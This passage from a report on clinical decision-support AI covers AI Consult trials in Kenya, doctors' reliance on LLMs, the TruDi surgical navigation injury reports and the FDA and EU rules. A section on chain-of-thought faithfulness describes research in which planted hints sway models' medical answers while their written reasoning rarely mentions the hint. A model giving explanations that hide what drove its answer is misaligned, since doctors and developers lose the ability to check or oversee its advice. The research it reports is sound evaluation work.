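3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green shows a tick, and yellow shows a bell that the officer may ignore. Red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.
4. The officer decides what to do. If the officer changes the record, the software checks it again.

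*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the AI tool. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
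|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 | 17 |

The failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The direction of the effect probably changed because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the other. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect.

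The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000 patients. A trial of a narrower AI tool, with sicker patients, did find fewer deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes this trial of 15,965 hospital patients, in which software warned physicians when an electrocardiogram suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others.

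AI Consult improved the records. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But the trial detected no improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the management of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

Running GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool. The $0.04 excludes Penda's software and staff, and OpenAI's spending on training the model. It is also little evidence of whether a simpler tool would have done as well. In 2019 and 2020, Penda had built fixed decision trees into its records system to remind officers how to treat some common conditions. Within a year of that change and other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. The readable decision trees may therefore have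 produced the easiest gains before Penda introduced the language model.

### Training and rollout

An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had more promising results. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians then judged the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

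| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could easily be due to chance. At that stage, clinicians who could see the tool's red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Meanwhile, Penda found that the tool was responding too slowly and fixed it. Managers then coached clinicians individually, chose a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group.

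The reductions in errors did not measurably benefit patients. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees co-wrote it.

The physicians also judged the visits only from records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so a clinician who gave the same care but recorded more of it would have appeared to make fewer errors. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

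The later trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain its small effect on patients. It also began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among its users, a sign that they were avoiding mistakes before any warning appeared.

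### Wrong advice and ignored advice

In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The verdicts were informative, but the tool failed to flag many of the errors the physicians found.

Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. An older version of the system, which clinicians had to consult by pressing a button, did worse. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, or 7.8%, and 67 of them reached the final notes. When Penda had earlier audited 100 cases from that version's first months, it found none. If the true rate was 7.8%, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice only about three times in 10,000, so the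 two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. In the randomised trial, they fully followed 19.5% of the reviewed red alerts, although the experts considered about 92% of the alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. During the 2025 study, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

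Advice is easiest to use safely when the clinician can check it immediately. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find a baby's heart defect. She listened with a stethoscope and heard the abnormal sound herself. The case fits Rudin's exception for black boxes whose output a person can verify, since her check did not depend on how GPT-4o had reached its advice.

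Penda's staff could also correct the tool without reading its weights. When early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, the staff rewrote GPT-4o's instructions and examples. This is much quicker than retraining a network, and clinicians can take part because the instructions are in plain English. But an instruction does not remove what a model has learned, so somebody still has to test whether the model follows it.

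### Doctors with a chatbot and the chatbot alone

Doctors who are given a good model may not perform as well as the model does. In one early trial described in the internal medicine review, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a larger benefit. They built CORA, which searches medical texts and links its answers to sources, and tested it with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answers and could then change their own. The last two rows of the table are derived from the study's counts of who was right on each question.

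| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
| Doctors with CORA | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 87.5% |
| Doctors who always knew whether to follow CORA | 94.0% |

The doctors would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer the model gave, and higher still if they had rejected only the wrong ones. Like Agarwal's radiologists, they had trouble judging when to defer to the AI. This does not show that clinics could do without doctors, because each written question already contained the facts that someone in a clinic has to collect.

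Other recent experiments have also found clear gains. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, with and without Google's AMIE system. Specialists who did not know which assessments had involved AI found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. The developers had adapted AMIE to this specialty, and the cardiologists could question it. In one case, AMIE invented an abnormality in the heart muscle but withdrew the claim when a cardiologist challenged it. The cardiologists reported a probably significant invention of this kind in 6.5% of cases. The study used old records, so it could not show whether patients would have done better.

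Less experienced doctors may gain the most from language-model support. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, this support raised the share of correct treatment decisions among non-specialists from 60% to 85%. The improvement among expert specialists was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why stated reasons can mislead

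Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. In the notation of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), slightly simplified, the model M first writes reasoning c in response to a question x, and then gives an answer y:

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c).

The symbol ~ means that the model picks the text at random according to the probabilities it calculates. Because the question x appears in both steps, a detail in the question can change the answer directly, without appearing in the reasoning, or influence which reasons the model writes down.

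Researchers test for this by planting a hint. They record a model's normal answer, then add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is not the answer the model gave. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. A similar hint could easily reach a model in practice, for instance when a referral letter names the diagnosis another doctor suspects.

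*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) ran a hint test on medical questions with versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are the results when the hint was wrong:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Mentioned the hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

A doctor who read the reasons ChatGPT or Gemini gave would usually have seen no sign that the hint had changed the answer. All three companies have since released newer models, which these figures do not cover.

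Researchers can also test a model by changing a fact about the patient. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses cases such as that of a 46-year-old unemployed woman with HIV who misses her medicines every other day. If a model recommends a different treatment when the case is edited to say she has a job, but its explanation mentions only her blood results, the explanation has left out something that affected the decision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds a demographic label to a case to see whether the answer changes. It also tests whether a model can name a realistic change to the patient that would make another answer more appropriate.

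*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint slightly biases each sentence of the reasoning. The written steps would then really have led to the answer, but a reader would not know why the model produced those steps. The paper proposes rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning to find where the answer shifts.

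Explanations can also be useful when they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a predictor a model's assessment of one patient, along with the model's reasons, and tests whether the reasons help the predictor anticipate how the model would assess a slightly different patient. The paper argues that they do, which would mean the reasons contain real information about the model's behaviour.

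When a language model gives a reason for its advice, a doctor can more safely treat it as a claim about the patient than as an account of how the model reached its answer. If the reason is that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the allergy is worth checking whether or not it influenced the answer. A developer checking whether the model relies on a shortcut needs to know what influenced the answer, and the model's own explanation is weak evidence of that.

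### None of the other answers

A model may also recognise an exam question without being able to work out the answer. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) describes a test in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the right diagnosis should notice that it was missing and choose the new option. GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, answered 85% of the original questions correctly but only 49% of the altered ones.

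The change also makes the questions harder, and doctors might lose marks too, because choosing "none" requires enough confidence to reject every other option, not just a comparison to find the best one. The result is still a reason not to treat an exam score as a measure of how a model will perform on unfamiliar cases. The commentary on GPT-5 proposes the test as future work and gives no result for that model, so GPT-4o's failure should not be assumed to apply to current systems.

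### Sources, internal features and logs

Linking answers to sources gives doctors something to check besides the model's reasoning. CORA searches a database of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, checks whether it has found enough evidence and searches again if not. On questions written from case reports newer than the models' training data, CORA raised GPT-5's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.5% and that of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only the 44% of questions for which CORA found enough evidence within three attempts.

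The links helped doctors accept good advice but made bad advice more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether each source supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

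The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. Overall, sources were still a useful sign of whether an answer was right. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support for its answer and on 66% of the rest.

Other researchers try to interpret a network's internal numbers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) is about decoding and steering answers that a model has committed to in advance. If software can read the final answer from those numbers before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning it then writes probably did not produce the answer. This work requires access to the internal numbers, and OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights, so Penda could not have checked AI Consult this way.

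Hospitals can keep records of what a model does without such access. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared format called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the log records the time, the model's version, who or what called it, the patient, the inputs and the output. It can also store intermediate steps, the user's feedback and what later happened to the patient.

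One of the four pilots logged a language model that extracts information for sepsis quality reports in San Diego. COMPOSER's developers have also used a language model there to check borderline scores. The pilot software ran each question through the model several times. The answers always agreed on whether a patient was pregnant, but agreement was only 86% on whether the patient had an infection. Repeating a question can reveal unstable answers, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

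A different kind of model, which warns of organ failure in a Swiss intensive care unit, gave patients lower risk scores when their laboratory results were old. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average score was 0.18 when the last result was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Staff could have mistaken a score that fell for lack of recent tests for a sign that the patient was improving. The developers' earlier tests had found only a minor effect because those tests left out periods when key measurements were missing.

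Logs are most useful if outsiders can study them. Agweyu and colleagues have published the instructions that AI Consult gives GPT-4o, and plan to release the anonymised notes, the model's advice and the experts' ratings from the 2,000 reviewed visits. Other researchers could then run newer models on the same notes to see whether those models repeat GPT-4o's mistakes.

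## Injury reports and rules for AI medical devices

Logs of a model's inputs and outputs would be most useful after an injury, when someone has to work out what went wrong. In the United States, the public record consists mainly of short reports to the FDA, which rarely contain that information. The reports on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, show how little such reports can establish.

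### The TruDi navigation system

A surgical navigation system tracks the tip of an instrument inside the patient's head and shows its position on a scan. Sinus surgeons use one because the brain, the optic nerves and the carotid arteries are close by and often out of sight. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that its TruDi navigation system would use machine learning. The company said the new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

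Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, compares the reports from before and after that change. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. These unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. According to the reports, one patient leaked spinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

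Both stroke patients sued in Texas. One suit claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and went ahead even though the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify this claim and does not say what the 80% measures, which could be how often the software labels anatomy correctly or how often it locates the instrument correctly. The same surgeon performed both operations and had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent.

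Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its findings in February 2026. By May, the injury law firm Morgan & Morgan had a web page about TruDi lawsuits. The page may bring more claims, but it is not evidence of fault.

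### TruDi's recalls

The alleged fault does not match the AI's stated job. The AI labels anatomy and plans routes, while most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument, which also depends on tracking and calibration. A wrong label could still mislead a surgeon, and the lawsuits allege that the AI made the whole system less reliable. But TruDi has also shown instruments in the wrong place for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, as its recalls show:

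| Recall began | Part | Problem | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Suction instruments | Calibration fault, tip orientation shown wrongly | three lots |
| November 2021 | Suction instruments | Calibration fault, accuracy possibly below specification | 1,543 |
| September 2023 | Navigation software used with certain curettes (scraping tools) | Tip location shown wrongly | 141 |
| July 2024 | Suction instruments | Calibration fault, tip location shown wrongly | 265 |
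| October 2025 | Adapter used with certain patient trackers | Accuracy possibly below specification | 1,198 |

The 2019 entry comes from RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z* and the 2023 entry from FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). The others come from RegDataLab's copies of recall records (2021, 2024, 2025).

The first recall came two years before Acclarent added AI. The second was issued over possible damage to the carotid artery, the injury alleged in both lawsuits, so a badly calibrated suction tube could cause such an injury even if an algorithm played no part. The FDA attributed the 2023 problem to a "Software Design Change", but its record does not mention AI or explain the change. Reuters does not connect either operation with a recalled part. The recalls therefore suggest other possible causes of the injuries but do not show which is right.

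A surgeon can check the displayed position without understanding the software. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017) passed on FDA advice to touch a recognisable landmark with the instrument, compare its real position with the display, and stop relying on the system if the two disagree. This check works whether the error comes from an algorithm or a calibration fault, and it resembles Rudin's example of a doctor who compares a computer-drawn outline with the scan. But the surgeon needs a landmark in view, and between checks the display gives no sign that a position is wrong. In one of the lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

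### Why the reports cannot settle the cause

Reports rose from 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly nine times as many. Whether the rate per operation also rose depends on how often surgeons used TruDi, and Reuters gives no figures for that. Suppose surgeons used it in 1,000 operations a year before the change. If they used it in 9,000 a year afterwards, the rate stayed at just under 3 reports per 1,000 operations. If they used it in only 2,000, the rate rose almost fivefold, to 12.5.

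People may also have become more likely to report problems, since the 2023 recall notice asked customers to do so. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, while many incidents are never reported to it. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate rates, compare devices or track changes over time, and comparing TruDi reports from before and after 2021 is an example of the last. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* adds that the number of reports cannot by itself show that a problem exists. The reports are more useful for deciding which devices to investigate.

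Problems like those reported for TruDi have also been reported for other navigation systems. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) analysed 1,565 reports to the FDA on sinus navigation systems, including 427 of device imprecision and 14 of spinal fluid leaks. Leaks were much more common in reports of imprecision than in reports of other device problems, so imprecise navigation is a plausible cause of injury. The study did not compare systems with and without AI.

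Opacity makes these difficulties worse. The surgeon sees only the final display, which combines sensors, calibration and software, so they may be able to report that the position was wrong but not which component was at fault. The FDA's database has fields for a device's lot number and expiry date, but none for an algorithm's inputs or outputs. The agency also blanks out trade secrets before publishing a report. StarFish Medical, a device consultancy, points out that the database has no way to report faults specific to AI, such as a gradual loss of accuracy as patients change.

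Investigators might be able to find the cause without reading the network's weights. If a hospital had stored the scan, the tracker's signals and the software version, engineers could replay the operation with the AI switched on and off. Without those records, the cause might remain in doubt even if the algorithm were completely readable.

Silent failures are especially likely to be missing from the reports, because a doctor who does not notice an error cannot report it. For example, the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed were discovered only when researchers compared its scores with patients' records. A small number of injury reports is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, just as a large number is weak evidence that its algorithm is dangerous.

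### Reports and recalls across AI devices

Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI. Only 115 (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern mechanical faults or user mistakes, but some may involve an algorithm that the person reporting had no reason to suspect.

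At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors, which use deep learning, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to the way data were displayed or to user confusion, and said no patient was harmed. Medtronic declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. Another report claimed that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled parts of the fetus. The report did not mention any harm, and the program's owner said it did not indicate a safety issue.

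Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company has usually acknowledged a problem. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to Reuters. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in use.

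These records do not show that the AI was at fault. TruDi is an AI device, but four of its five recalls listed above concerned suction instruments or an adapter. To test the claim that opaque models fail badly, researchers would have to separate recalls caused by an algorithm from the rest and compare opaque algorithms with readable ones.

### How few devices have been through trials

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and published research for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

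| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The other 1,354 devices are not necessarily harmful or untested. Companies may have given the FDA accuracy studies that they never published, and a search can miss a trial that does not name the device clearly. A program that measures organ size may not need a trial that counts deaths. But most authorised devices have no published trial for doctors to rely on, which limits the argument by some opponents of interpretability that good trials make it unnecessary to understand a model.

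The rules explain much of this gap. The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs, but most makers of AI devices only have to show that a product is similar enough to one already on the market. The older product may contain no AI, as Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters. *K231862* (2023), an FDA clearance record, shows that the agency cleared version 3 of TruDi only 28 days after Acclarent applied.

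FDA staff have also had less time to examine each device. A unit of about 40 scientists had been testing medical AI for weaknesses, such as performance that worsened over time. About 15 of them left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and former employees told Reuters that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, said the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

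### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether a program counts as a medical device can depend on whether a doctor can follow its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
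3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A chest X-ray network fails the first condition, no matter how readable it is. A deep network that uses hospital records may pass the first three and fail the fourth. The law does not ban such a network, but the FDA regulates it and so examines software that the doctor cannot.

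Readable software can avoid both kinds of scrutiny if nobody takes the chance to review it. A rule to send home pneumonia patients who have asthma could meet the fourth condition because a doctor can read it, but the doctor would still have to notice that the rule is dangerous.

The FDA's guidance explains how the agency interprets the test but is not legally binding. The 2022 version recommended that developers describe in plain language how an algorithm works, what data they used and how they validated it, even if the software is complex or proprietary. This leaves some doubt about opaque models, because a description of a network's training may help a doctor decide whether to trust it in general but doesn't explain an individual patient's score. The guidance also listed sepsis alert software among the products the FDA regards as devices. Duke had treated Sepsis Watch as decision support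 when it introduced the network in 2018.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. In the earlier version, the agency expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. But a single answer gives them fewer alternatives to consider, which could matter when a tired doctor is inclined to accept it.

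Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but has no general duty to keep measuring the device's accuracy at each hospital. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising this draft and writing draft advice on generative AI.

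### Information about models in record software

Other federal rules cover models that come with electronic record systems, whether or not the FDA treats them as devices. The government office that certifies record software finalised these rules in December 2023. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, notes in its principles on AI that developers must make certain information about AI in these systems available to physicians and other users.

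The required information includes a model's purpose, the patients it was trained on, uses to avoid, results of tests on outside data, and how the developer monitors and updates it. A hospital could use this information to ask why a sepsis model performs worse locally than in validation. But developers do not have to publish their formulas or explain individual scores, so an opaque model can comply as easily as a readable one. The rule mainly reduces secrecy, which was the chief source of opacity in version 1 of Epic's model.

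In December 2025 the same office proposed dropping these disclosure requirements as part of a broader plan to cut the rules for certified software. Hospitals would then have to get the information through contracts, and a small hospital may have little power to insist on it.

A separate federal rule against discrimination requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from the algorithms they use. The AMA opposed this requirement when the government proposed it. Physicians can look for unequal results without seeing inside a model, but they need results from many patients, which one doctor seldom has.

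### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. Article 13 requires developers to make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it could cause harm.

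Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for signs of trouble, and override or stop it. Developers must also help these overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions in experiments.

Neither article requires a model whose calculations a person can follow. A developer might offer a saliency map to help users interpret the output, but such maps were poor at revealing when a model had wrongly flagged a chest X-ray. A hospital would benefit more if the developer supplied performance figures for patients like the hospital's own and let it choose its own threshold.

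The Act requires more after deployment than the American rules do. Developers must collect performance data throughout a system's life and report serious incidents. Hospitals must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Such logs could help investigators reconstruct a surgery like those in the TruDi lawsuits.

Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028. The following month it proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would be regulated more through device law. Legislators can amend or reject either proposal, so developers should check the latest legal text before planning around either date.

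### Who answers for an error

Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, told Medical Brief that patients who sue over an AI error could find it hard to get information about the product's inner workings, propose a reasonable alternative design, or show that the AI caused the injury. The companies and hospitals involved may also blame one another or have contracts that shift the cost.

Several companies have been involved with TruDi. Acclarent says it only distributed the system and did not design or manufacture it. Biosense Webster is listed in FDA records as the original applicant, but Acclarent applied for clearance of version 3 and carried out several recalls. Integra now owns the product.

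Contracts can place much of the risk on doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Its developer escaped liability because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A doctor's power to overrule a program can thus protect its developer in court, even if the doctor had no practical way to tell that the program was wrong.

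To change this, the AMA called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants developers to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a product, the AMA thinks that organisation should be responsible for harmful errors. One of its examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete test results that the physician cannot check.

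The AMA has been making this case since at least the summer, when it announced a liability framework and called for clear accountability. The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also targets contract clauses that protect vendors from claims (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

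Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, arguing that flaws are hard to identify because many products are black boxes. In comments to the FDA, healthcare providers similarly argued that the makers of generative AI are best equipped to evaluate it and should be responsible for its safety (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

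Each group wants rules that would leave more of the work or cost to others, but their arguments are not equally strong on every point. Developers know how they built a model and can compare its results across many hospitals. A hospital can more easily notice that its patients or scanners have changed, and it controls the records needed to check outcomes. As several earlier cases showed, it can detect a loss of accuracy without reading a network's weights. Opacity is therefore a good reason for developers to share test results and help with investigations, but it does little to justify hospitals leaving all the monitoring to them.

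Doctors have a good argument for a legal shield when they can't see an error at the bedside. In the experiment with deliberately biased models, the threat of lawsuits would not have given clinicians the information they lacked. That threat could also make doctors follow bad advice, since some of Duke's emergency physicians feared being sued if they decided against treatment after a sepsis warning. But doctors still need a reason to check an output when checking is easy, as when a surgeon tests an instrument against a landmark. A legal shield that covered careless use would weaken that reason, and much would depend on how courts interpreted "as intended".

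The AMA also wants AI tools that are easier to inspect. Its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* sets out a policy of promoting enough transparency and explainability for physicians to make sound decisions, including information about the quality and sources of medical evidence. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that the AMA will press for regular audits of AI used in clinical review, with extra audits after significant changes to a model or its training data.

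Deciding who pays for an injury does not ensure that anyone repairs the model. Agyei therefore separates legal liability from professional accountability, hospital governance and regulatory oversight, and proposes assigning responsibility for each stage of a system's life. These responsibilities include investigating incidents, telling patients what happened and giving them a way to seek redress, though existing law does not require all of them.
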